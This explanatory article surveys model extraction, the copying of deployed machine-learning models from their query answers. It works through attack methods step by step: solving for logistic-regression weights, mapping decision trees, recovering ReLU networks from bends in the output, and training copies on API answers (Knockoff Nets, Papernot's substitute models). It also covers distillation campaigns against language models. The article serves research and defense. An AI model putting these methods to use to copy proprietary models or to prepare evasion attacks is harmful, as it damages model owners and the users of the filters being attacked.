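# Model Extraction and Reverse Engineering of Deployed Machine-Learning Models as Security Incidents

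## What it means to copy a deployed model

Model extraction means rebuilding a machine-learning model, part of it, or its behaviour from its answers to queries, without needing access to the model's files. Security researchers have studied the practice, often called "model stealing", for about a decade, and AI companies now publicly accuse competitors of it.

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the function on many examples, compares the results with the desired ones, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the results. After training, the weights determine what the model does with any input. A deployed model is one that its owner has put to use, by building it into an application or by offering it to customers through an API, the interface through which their programs send it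 queries. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the deployment stage similarly. The target model is the deployed model that someone is trying to copy.

### What a customer sees

Many owners keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell only its predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues call such a model a black box, as opposed to a white-box model, which users may download and run.

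The simplest answer a model can return is a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Four of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed also returned confidence values, usually the probabilities that the model gave to the possible labels. The model calculates these probabilities from logits, its raw scores for each possible output. A standard formula, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so logits of 2 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam" become probabilities of 88% and 12%. Customers of a language model mostly see text. Some language models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text produced while working towards an answer, but companies usually hide the full version. Users of Google's Gemini models typically get a summary, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

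Every answer carries some information about the weights, because the weights produced it. Suppose a simple spam filter multiplies the number of links in a message by one weight and the number of words in capitals by another, adds a constant, and turns the resulting score into a probability. An outsider who knows that the filter has this form can calculate both weights and the constant from three answers. The probability for a message with no links and no words in capitals depends only on the constant, so the outsider can calculate the constant first. A message with one link and no words in capitals then lets the outsider calculate the weight for links, and a message with one word in capitals and no links does the same for the other weight.

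*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the general problem as finding weights θ such that f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub> for every query x<sub>i</sub> and answer y<sub>i</sub> collected so far. A bare label narrows the search much less than a probability does, since a filter that assigns "spam" a probability of 51% and one that assigns it 99% give the same label. The equations also become hard to set up and solve for networks with many layers. An outsider who cannot solve them can still train a second model on the queries and answers, and it will behave like the target without having its weights.

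### Extraction, reverse engineering and theft

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished system works inside. With AI, it often means taking apart the software that contains a model. A phone app that identifies plants without an internet connection has to include its model, so anyone who installs the app already has the weights. They may be encrypted or in an unfamiliar format, and the task is to find and unpack them. Reverse engineering can also use queries, as when Tramèr and colleagues worked out what type of model Amazon's service was running, which Amazon had documented only in part. Other methods need neither the software nor the model's ordinary answers. For example, an experiment that NIST includes under model extraction recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware running them.

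Weight theft means copying the file of weights itself, for example through a break-in or with the help of an insider. The thief gets an exact copy of the model. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, leaves weight theft out of its catalogue of attacks specific to AI because the methods are those of any other computer intrusion. Guarding the weights does little to stop someone from copying a model by querying it. *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, makes this point about American companies, which have invested heavily in guarding their weights while selling their models' answers to anyone with an account.

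Sources disagree about whether to call copying a model through queries "theft." Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it a form of intellectual property theft. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects that copiers never enter the developer's internal systems or download anything from them, and that the model remains a black box to them. On this view, if anything is unlawful, it is how the copier got access, for instance by using false identities.

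Training-data extraction targets the texts, images or records used to train a model, such as a patient's file, rather than the model itself. The literature sometimes treats the two kinds of extraction as one. Zhao and colleagues list the reconstruction of training data among the goals of model extraction, while NIST separates attacks on "data privacy" from attacks on "model privacy". Tramèr and colleagues observed that some older types of model keep individual training examples among their parameters, so anyone who copies such a model also gets some of the data. Otherwise, recovering training data involves different methods and raises separate concerns about the people in the records, and it falls outside model extraction as NIST and Kiribuchi and colleagues use the term.

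Sources define "model extraction" differently. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses it for cloning a model by repeated queries. NIST's glossary definition mentions only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and its parameters. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses "model stealing" for copying what a model does, and "model extraction" for deducing how its designers built it. A count of "extraction attacks" in one source may therefore leave out cases that another would include.

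### How close a copy has to be

People who copy models have different aims. The strictest would be to reproduce the same architecture with every weight identical. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is impossible from the model's answers alone for the usual kinds of neural network. A typical neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. Many different sets of weights therefore produce the same behaviour, and an attacker cannot determine from queries which set the deployed model uses.

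At best, an outsider can make a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. NIST paraphrases the idea more loosely, as a different model that "achieves similar performance at the prediction task", which is much easier to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues name two easier aims. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong, and accuracy is how often it gives the right answer.

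A copy's accuracy and its fidelity to the target can differ widely. Suppose a spam filter sorts 80 out of 100 test messages correctly, and its 20 mistakes are all spam that it lets through. A copy also gets 80 right, but it lets through 20 different spam messages. The copy is as accurate as the target, yet the two disagree on 40 messages, so its fidelity is only 60%. This hardly matters to someone who wants a cheap spam filter, but the copy is useless to a spammer who wants to find out which messages will get through, because the target blocks all 20 spam messages that the copy lets through. Making the copy more accurate would not solve the spammer's problem. A filter that made no mistakes would have an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 80%, because it would disagree with the target on the 20 spam messages that the target lets through.

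Measured fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. Two models may agree on nearly all ordinary mail but differ on messages written to confuse them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured agreement both on data resembling the training examples and on inputs drawn at random from everything the model could accept. They called this "extraction accuracy", but later terminology would class it as fidelity because it compares the copy with the target. Functional equivalence means agreement on every possible input.

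Some outsiders want only one fact about the target, such as its size, the method its developers used to train it, or whether it contains convolutions, a type of layer common in image recognition. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) gives the last two as examples. Many such facts are hyperparameters, settings that developers choose rather than numbers that training produces. Knowing them does not give an outsider a working copy, but Zhao and colleagues note that companies often regard them as proprietary because they reflect design choices and expertise.

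### Distillation

The usual way to copy a language model's behaviour is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Originally, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. If the teacher labels a photograph "dog" with 80% probability and "wolf" with 19%, the student also learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf. According to Sokhansanj, the term now also covers training on a stronger model's written answers and, where available, its reasoning traces, and sometimes using the stronger model to judge the student's work. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different architecture. How much it gains depends in part on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

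Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers distil their own large models into small ones that answer faster, cost less to run, or fit on a phone. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions, according to CNAS. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post accusing three Chinese laboratories of copying from the company's model Claude, also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

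Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher's owner has forbidden, usually in the terms of service. Companies call large cases "distillation attacks". A campaign is a large number of queries, often from many accounts, that one actor directs at copying one model. Permitted and forbidden distillation can use the same training procedure, and Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish them by intent and legitimacy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that each of the methods it describes also has harmless uses, which makes detection hard. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised copying on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under that adversary's jurisdiction, which excludes the same conduct by a domestic competitor.

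### Why people copy models

The most obvious motive for copying a model is money. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2019 language model, very small by 2026 standards, and report that each training run used hardware costing $61,000. They add that finding a good design often costs more than the final run. Someone who copies the result avoids much of that expense. A customer who pays by the query may also copy a model to stop paying, which hurts an owner who planned to recover the cost of training through fees. Anthropic gives the same motive for campaigns against language models, saying that a competitor can acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Anyone building a rival product wants an accurate model and has no reason to reproduce the target's mistakes.

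Fidelity matters most to people preparing a further attack. They can test any number of inputs on a copy running on their own computer, where the provider can't log the inputs or close the account. RAND's *Model Extraction* compares such copies to "training ranges" on which attackers look for weaknesses before attacking the original. Attackers can also inspect the copy's weights, which allows stronger methods for finding adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. If the copy is faithful enough, many of these will also fool the target. Knowing how a spam or fraud filter works is valuable for the same reason. Attackers may also want a model without restrictions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safety measures.

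Others hope to learn trade secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that stealing a technology company's secrets used to require breaking into its network, whereas trying to clone selected abilities of a language model requires only legitimate API access. Much of what they obtain may not legally count as a trade secret. Trade secret protection requires reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and Sokhansanj argues that ordinary outputs, which anyone with an account can see, will seldom qualify. Full hidden reasoning or the probabilities of individual words would have a stronger claim to protection, but as of July 2026 Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that anyone had obtained them.

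Computer security conventionally sorts harms by whether they affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A spam filter loses confidentiality when outsiders learn its weights, integrity when someone manipulates it into passing spam, and availability when a flood of requests keeps it from sorting mail. Kiribuchi and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues both put model extraction under confidentiality. NIST puts it under "privacy", which researchers in this field now use to cover confidentiality as well. The target keeps working as before, and a copy leads to a loss of integrity only if someone uses it to prepare another attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group nevertheless writes that extraction does not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services, and that the risk falls on developers and providers rather than average users. This is easiest to reconcile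 with the other classifications if Google means its users' secrets rather than its own. Whose secrets count also affects whether copying a model is a security incident, a term with competing definitions.

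## What mathematics shows can be recovered from a model's answers

Three answers are enough to recover the simple spam filter because it is a logistic regression, one of the most common kinds of model. Such a model describes each input x by d numbers, called features. Its score, w·x + b, is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant b, and it returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(w·x + b)</sup>). An outsider who receives p can undo the last step:

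log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

The outsider chose x and can calculate the left-hand side with the natural logarithm, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant. With d + 1 independent equations, the outsider can solve for all of them.

Suppose the filter counts links (x<sub>1</sub>) and words in capitals (x<sub>2</sub>), and an outsider sends it three messages.

| Links | Words in capitals | Probability of spam | log(p/(1 − p)) |
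|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 35.43% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 66.82% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 69.00% | 0.8 |

The equations are w<sub>1</sub> + 2w<sub>2</sub> + b = −0.6, 3w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + b = 0.7 and 2w<sub>1</sub> + 4w<sub>2</sub> + b = 0.8. Subtracting the first from each of the others leaves 2w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub> = 1.3 and w<sub>1</sub> + 2w<sub>2</sub> = 1.4, so w<sub>1</sub> = 0.8, w<sub>2</sub> = 0.3 and b = −2. The outsider can now work out the filter's answer to any message without sending it. For example, a message with two links and one word in capitals scores −0.1, a probability of 47.5%, so the filter just lets it through.

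The messages have to be independent. If the third had contained five links and no capitals, its score of 2.0 could have been calculated from the other two, because each step of two more links and one fewer capital adds 1.3. The outsider would then have had only two useful equations for three unknowns.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained on public data. Copying the models with two possible labels took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The queries would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price at the time. The number of queries needed depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data.

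A model with more than two labels returns several probabilities per query, and so gives several equations. These equations are no longer linear, and Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically, adjusting the unknown weights until the calculated probabilities matched the model's answers. One query per unknown was always enough for logistic regressions, but small neural networks took more. For a network with 20 neurons between its inputs and outputs and 2,225 unknowns, 2,225 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. With neural networks, the numerical search can also settle on a wrong solution, so an exact copy is not guaranteed.

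### Decision trees and the tests on Amazon and BigML

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and ends at a "leaf", which holds a label and a confidence value. A tree has no smooth formula to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify the leaf. Two inputs that get the same label and the same confidence have probably reached the same leaf.

In their example, a tree sorts objects by size and colour, and a red object of size 50 reaches a certain leaf. Red objects of sizes 0 and 100 reach different leaves, so the tree must split on size between them. By repeatedly halving the interval, the outsider finds that the leaf covers sizes from 40 to 60. The outsider then varies the colour in the same way, and repeats the procedure from each new leaf until every leaf found has been explored.

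BigML, a company that let customers sell access to their models, also accepted queries with features left out. When a tree reached a split on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the value stored there, which allowed an outsider to uncover the tree from the top down. For a tree with 318 leaves, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Incomplete queries also helped when many leaves returned the same label and confidence. For one tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence, they raised the copy's agreement with the original on random inputs from 86% to 100%.

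The researchers then attacked models running on Amazon's and BigML's live services. They had trained these models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's models.

| Service | Training data | Queries | Seconds | Amazon's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Circles (artificial data) | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
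| Amazon | Adult incomes | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |
| BigML | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 | – |
| BigML | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 | – |

Every copy matched its target on all the inputs tested. Amazon's service had unintentionally made copying harder. By default, it sorted numerical features into bins before the model saw them, and outsiders did not know the bin edges. The researchers found the edges by moving each feature through its range and noting where the answer jumped. Waiting for the services to reply took most of the time.

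### When the service returns only a label

An owner can make a model harder to recover by returning labels without probabilities. The basic method for working from labels alone predates the commercial services. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied spammers who, unlike the attackers in earlier work, start without perfect knowledge of the filter they want to get past. Lowd and Meek gave efficient ways to reverse engineer linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, and tested these methods on real spam data.

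The method starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then repeatedly halves the gap between them to find the point where the label changes. At that point, w·x + b = 0. If the example filter accepted fractional counts, an outsider would find this point at 2.5 links with no capitals and at 6⅔ capitals with no links, so the weights for links and capitals must be in the ratio 0.8 to 0.3. Their absolute size remains unknown, but multiplying both weights and the constant by the same positive number changes no label, so the copy still sorts every message as the target does.

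Tramèr and colleagues found that this method needed about 2,050 queries on average for their two-label models, about 50 times as many as with probabilities. The method does not work for models with more than two labels. For those, they trained copies on the labels, choosing queries near the current copy's boundary between labels, and needed about 100 times as many queries as with probabilities to reach 99.9% agreement. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack that uses them, and with two or three places that attack still did far better on these models than one using labels alone.

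### How bends in the output reveal a neural network

The typical neuron described earlier, which passes on its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A network of these neurons is piecewise linear, meaning that its output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off and changes the slope. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these changes in slope to recover the weights, building on earlier work that had done so for one or two layers. They compared the network's answers to slightly different inputs, a technique borrowed from cryptanalysts, who use it to find the secret keys of ciphers.

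A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the method. The outsider knows how the network is arranged but none of the numbers in it:

f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = 3·max(0, 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> − 1) + max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + 4x<sub>2</sub> + 5)

The outsider begins by looking for a bend, holding x<sub>2</sub> at 1 and varying x<sub>1</sub>. At x<sub>1</sub> = 0 the output is 9 and rises by 1 per unit of x<sub>1</sub>. At x<sub>1</sub> = 3 it is 24 and rises by 7 per unit. The slopes differ, so a neuron must switch somewhere between these two points. The lines with these slopes meet at x<sub>1</sub> = 1, at a height of 10. A query at that point returns 10, which confirms the bend. Any other answer would have meant several bends, and the outsider would have split the interval and searched each half.

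Next the outsider measures the bend in different directions. At the point (1, 1), the slope along x<sub>1</sub> changes from 1 to 7, a difference of 6, and the slope along x<sub>2</sub> changes from 1 to 4, a difference of 3. The second neuron is on throughout and adds the same slope on both sides of the bend, so these differences come from the first neuron alone. Its weights must therefore be in the ratio 2 to 1 in size. When both inputs increase together, the slope changes by 3, which is 6 − 3 rather than 6 + 3, so the weights have opposite signs. The neuron's sum is zero at the bend, so weights of 2 and −1 require a constant of −1.

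This leaves the scale and the overall sign unknown. The scale does not matter, because a larger outgoing weight can make up for smaller incoming ones. The sign matters because 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> − 1 and −2x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + 1 produce the same bend but switch on at opposite sides of it. To find the sign, the outsider recovers the second neuron's weights in the same way, then moves from (1, 1) while keeping the second neuron's sum constant, adding four units of x<sub>1</sub> for every unit of x<sub>2</sub> taken away. The output rises in that direction and stays at 10 in the reverse direction. The first neuron is therefore on where the output rises, which fits 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> − 1. Once both neurons are known, the outsider can find the outgoing weights by solving linear equations.

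For a network with several layers, the outsider recovers the first layer, calculates what it passes on, and treats those numbers as the inputs to the next. Three things become harder:

- Bends from all the layers appear together. Different bends of one first-layer neuron give the same weights each time, while bends from deeper neurons give inconsistent ones, so the outsider keeps the results that repeat.
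- The outsider can no longer set a layer's inputs freely. About half of them are zero at any given point, so each bend reveals only some of a neuron's weights, and the outsider has to piece together the results from many bends.
- In a wide layer it may be impossible to move one neuron's sum while holding the others still. The 2020 method then had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of n neurons has 2<sup>n</sup> of them.

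The method recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 128 neurons. This took under an hour and about three million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 0.00000003. The deepest network it recovered had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

### Deeper networks

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids the search for signs. At a bend, the method nudges the input in a direction that changes one neuron's sum a lot and the others' only a little, and then nudges it the opposite way. On the side where the neuron is off, it blocks the change, so the output usually moves less. Other neurons can mask this difference at any one bend, so the method combines evidence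 from 200 bends. Its running time is polynomial, growing as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each added neuron.

They tested the new method on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.25 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Trying every combination of signs in a single layer would have meant 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. The new method took about four minutes per neuron, or about 32 minutes for the whole network on 256 processor cores working in parallel. The network was large for this line of research, but its accuracy was only 52%, when the best models reached 99.5%.

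The 32 minutes cover only the recovery of the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment treated the rest of the weights as already known, and that in practice the 2020 method for finding them fails after the third hidden layer. One earlier implementation ran for 36 hours on a fourth layer and recovered six of its 16 neurons. The method fails partly because so many neurons are off. In the network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues used, each layer had 256 neurons, but an outsider could vary the signals leaving the deeper layers in only about 68 independent directions, so one bend gives too few equations to find a neuron's weights. An outsider can also mistake bends from later layers for bends in the layer under attack.

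Liu and colleagues combined equations from more bends, filtered out the misleading ones, and achieved what they describe as the first complete extraction in polynomial time. Their two targets each had eight hidden layers of eight neurons. Extracting the smaller, with about 6,800 parameters, took roughly 300 million queries and under two hours. The larger, with about 25,000, took over 900 million queries and more than 19 hours. In both cases they recovered over 99% of the weights that could affect the output, but for about a quarter of inputs the answer depended on at least one missing weight. On a third network, with 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

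Other work extracts networks from labels alone. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, did this for networks with at most four hidden neurons. A month later, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. An outsider who sees only "dog" or "car" cannot measure slopes, but can find the boundary where one label changes to the other. The boundary is flat until it reaches a point where a neuron switches, where it usually bends. The method follows the boundary from bend to bend and uses its shape to recover the neurons.

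Researchers dispute how far this extends. Liu and colleagues note that the fourth layer of that network is much narrower than the third, which avoids the problems they found in deeper networks. Ito, Miura and Todo object in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that some neurons are almost always on. Finding the rare inputs that switch them off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth, so the attack does not always run in polynomial time. They propose getting the missing information from later layers instead. Sign recovery was still a research problem in September 2026, when *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* appeared.

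*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much depth still matters. Its method could inspect the target's internal signals and parameters, which no real outsider could do. Even so, it recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest network tested. When that network used "leaky" ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero, the method recovered 51 to 57 neurons in that layer.

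### Networks that resist extraction

Some networks would take too many queries for any method of this kind to recover. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of two-layer networks with a width of 3k neurons, an outsider needs on the order of p<sup>k</sup> queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. Such a network can give the same answer almost everywhere and a different one in a tiny region that the outsider can only find by luck. If each input is a pixel with 256 possible brightness values, a network with a width of 30 neurons requires about 10<sup>24</sup> queries.

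They also showed that checking whether two networks always give the same answers is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. Researchers know of no efficient general method for any NP-hard problem, and most believe none exists. So an outsider may have a perfect copy without being able to prove it. The 2020 attack paper estimated its copies' errors from a billion random inputs and, where possible, calculated an upper limit from the weights.

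Canales-Martínez and colleagues recount that Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that, given a fixed list of inputs and answers, it is NP-complete (hard in the same sense as above) to decide whether even a network of three neurons could have produced them. This barrier matters much less to an attacker who can choose the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues cite a result showing that, for deep networks with random weights, methods that learn only from statistical averages over examples need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. The result does not rule out the attacks that look for bends, because they do not rely only on such averages.

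In 1994 Fefferman proved that the complete set of answers from a network with smooth, S-shaped activation functions determines its weights, apart from changes that don't affect the answers, such as reordering the neurons. The proof gives no practical way of finding the weights. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives a polynomial-time method that recovers almost every two-layer ReLU network exactly, and three-layer ones under extra conditions.

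The hardness results give owners little assurance that their models will resist extraction, because they concern the worst cases, and developers do not train models to be hard to extract. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* argues that, since cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen queries, it would be surprising if neural networks, which developers optimise for accuracy, happened to withstand them too.

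### Why the methods do not yet reach large deployed models

Large models are protected for now mostly because they do not meet the assumptions behind the attacks. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume that the outsider can send any numbers as input, receives the raw output, and knows the architecture. They also assume that the network consists of fully connected ReLU layers and calculates with 64-bit numbers.

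Limited precision may be the hardest of these to overcome. To measure a slope near one bend without crossing another, the outsider must take very small steps, and rounding can hide the resulting change in the output. Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 attack, an error of one part in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover without extra corrections. Liu and colleagues name rounding as the main limit on their complete attack, even with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Large models commonly run on 16-bit numbers, which hold about three. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason the polynomial-time attacks do not apply to the image models it studies.

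The assumption that an attacker can choose any input fails for language models. Text consists of separate symbols, so no prompt lies a millionth of the way between "dog" and "car". Canales-Martínez and colleagues list text among their open problems because slopes have no clear meaning there. Image services that accept ordinary picture files have a milder form of this problem, since each colour in a pixel usually has only 256 levels. Customers of a language model also don't normally see raw scores for all possible outputs, and the random choice of words in its replies adds noise.

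Owners of commercial models often keep the architecture secret. Researchers have begun to extract convolutional networks without knowing it, the subject of *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026). They have also moved beyond plain ReLU. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) deals with neurons whose response to negative sums is learned in training, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites attacks on several other types. Extending the attacks to transformers, the networks behind most language models, is a bigger step because transformers multiply signals by one another, so their output curves instead of running in straight pieces. Their last layer is linear, however, and researchers have recovered it from commercial language models.

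Even where the assumptions hold, an attack may need too many queries to be practical. At the price and speed Tramèr and colleagues recorded at Amazon in 2016, the 300 million queries for the 6,800-parameter network would cost about $30,000 and take almost a year if sent one after another.

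## Laboratory experiments in training a copy

Researchers can train a student model to imitate a network without knowing its architecture or having its outputs at 64-bit precision. They have copied far larger models this way than they can recover from bends in the output, but the copies are only approximate.

The procedure has changed little in ten years. The attacker gathers inputs, sends them to the target, stores each answer with its input, and trains a student on the pairs. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the two models' answers:

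L = −Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>k</sub> log ŷ<sub>k</sub>

Here y<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the target gives to label k, and ŷ<sub>k</sub> is the student's. If a filter gives a message an 80% probability of being spam and the student gives it 60%, the loss is −0.8 log 0.6 − 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.59. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the student also gives 80%. If the target returns only a label, the attacker gives that label a probability of 100%.

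Researchers then measure the student's accuracy and fidelity on inputs that were not used to train it. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses 60% of each dataset to train the target, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% for testing. This split is convenient, but it favors the attacker, whose inputs come from the same source as the target's training data.

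Neither measure shows how much the copy learned from the target. A copy that scores 80% has learned little if the same model scored 78% before it saw any of the target's answers. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) therefore defines an attacker's advantage as the copy's usefulness after the queries minus its usefulness before them. Many experiments do not report the model's usefulness before the queries.

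### Choosing which inputs to send

Queries cost money and may attract attention, so attackers want to learn as much as possible from each one. With active learning, the half-trained student helps to choose the next query. Dai and Dong write the rule as

x<sub>t</sub> = argmax<sub>x ∈ C<sub>t</sub></sub> α(x; f<sup>(t−1)</sup>)

where C<sub>t</sub> is the set of possible queries, f<sup>(t−1)</sup> is the student after the previous round, and α measures how uncertain the student is about x. For a model with two labels, one common measure is entropy, −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p). Suppose a half-trained copy of a spam filter gives one message a 99% probability of being spam and another 52%. Their entropies are 0.08 and 1.00, so the attacker sends the second message. The copy can already predict the filter's answer to the first.

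Dai and Dong simulated an attacker that copies language models. It measures uncertainty by how low a probability the student model assigns to a text, and it takes new topics from the target's earlier answers. They allowed it between 100 and 2,000 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on medicine, finance and law.

### Rough copies for preparing attacks

The early experiments differed mainly in what the attacker started with. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues gave their attacker almost nothing, and wanted a copy only to make adversarial examples. To create a target, they uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically for its customers. The resulting classifier was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels.

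To copy it, they drew 100 digits on a laptop's trackpad and had the target label them. They trained a student on these, then made a new image x′ from each existing image x:

x′ = x + λ · sgn(∂F<sub>y</sub>/∂x)

F<sub>y</sub> is the student's output for the label y that the target gave to x. The formula moves every pixel by a small step λ in the direction that raises this output, which produces images where the student's answers are changing. The target labelled the new images, and the researchers trained the student again. Each round doubled the number of images, so six rounds turned 100 into 6,400. The researchers proposed a way to limit this growth. For example, expanding only 400 images in each of the last three rounds would have reduced the total to 2,000. Students trained on random-noise queries failed to learn.

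The student classified only 67% of digits correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the test images that the researchers altered to fool the student. A student that started from 150 real test images reached 81.20% accuracy, and its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's model 84.24% of the time. In an experiment on traffic signs, adversarial examples from the least accurate of three students worked at least as well as those from the other two. A copy's accuracy is therefore a bad guide to how dangerous it is in an attacker's hands.

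### Copying with unrelated images

Papernot and colleagues still needed a few images of the kind the target classified. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tried to do without them in *Knockoff Nets*. Their attacker did not know the target's training data, its architecture, or even what its labels meant. The four target models recognised, respectively, 256 kinds of object, 200 species of bird, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five stages of an eye disease caused by diabetes.

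The queries were photographs from large public collections, mainly the 1.2 million in ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 categories. Those categories included only 1% of the bird species and none of the disease stages. Copies trained on randomly chosen photographs still performed well, including those with a different architecture from the target's. Earlier methods had been less successful on such networks. When Orekondy and colleagues tried the one developed by Tramèr and colleagues, the copies did no better than chance.

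Choosing images at random wastes queries, for instance by sending a bird classifier thousands of photographs of dogs. The researchers therefore also tested an adaptive method that learned which categories to draw from. It favoured images that the target classified with confidence, since these probably resembled the target's training data. It also favoured images that produced a variety of labels and images for which the student's output still differed from the target's. The method helped in some settings but not all.

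The copies succeeded partly because the targets and the students all began as pretrained networks, which had already learned general features of images from ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examined the method. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the copies performed well provided that both models had started from pretrained networks.

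Attackers can also train a generator to create the images, so they don't need a public collection. However, *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that two such methods need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

### Why accurate copies still disagree with the target

Jagielski and colleagues measured how much a target's answers help in training a copy. Their target was an image classifier with 193 million parameters that Facebook's researchers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker had the 1.3 million training photographs from ImageNet, without their labels. Jagielski's team trained one set of student models on the target's answers and another on ImageNet's human-assigned labels.

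The larger student learned slightly better from the target's answers than from human labels. With 10% of the photographs, it put the right label among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time after learning from the target, and 83.5% after learning from the human labels. With all the photographs, the figures were 94.3% and 93.7%. The experiment shows that querying a model can replace human labelling. It does not show that the attacker gained most of the student's ability from the photographs alone, because the comparison group also had labels.

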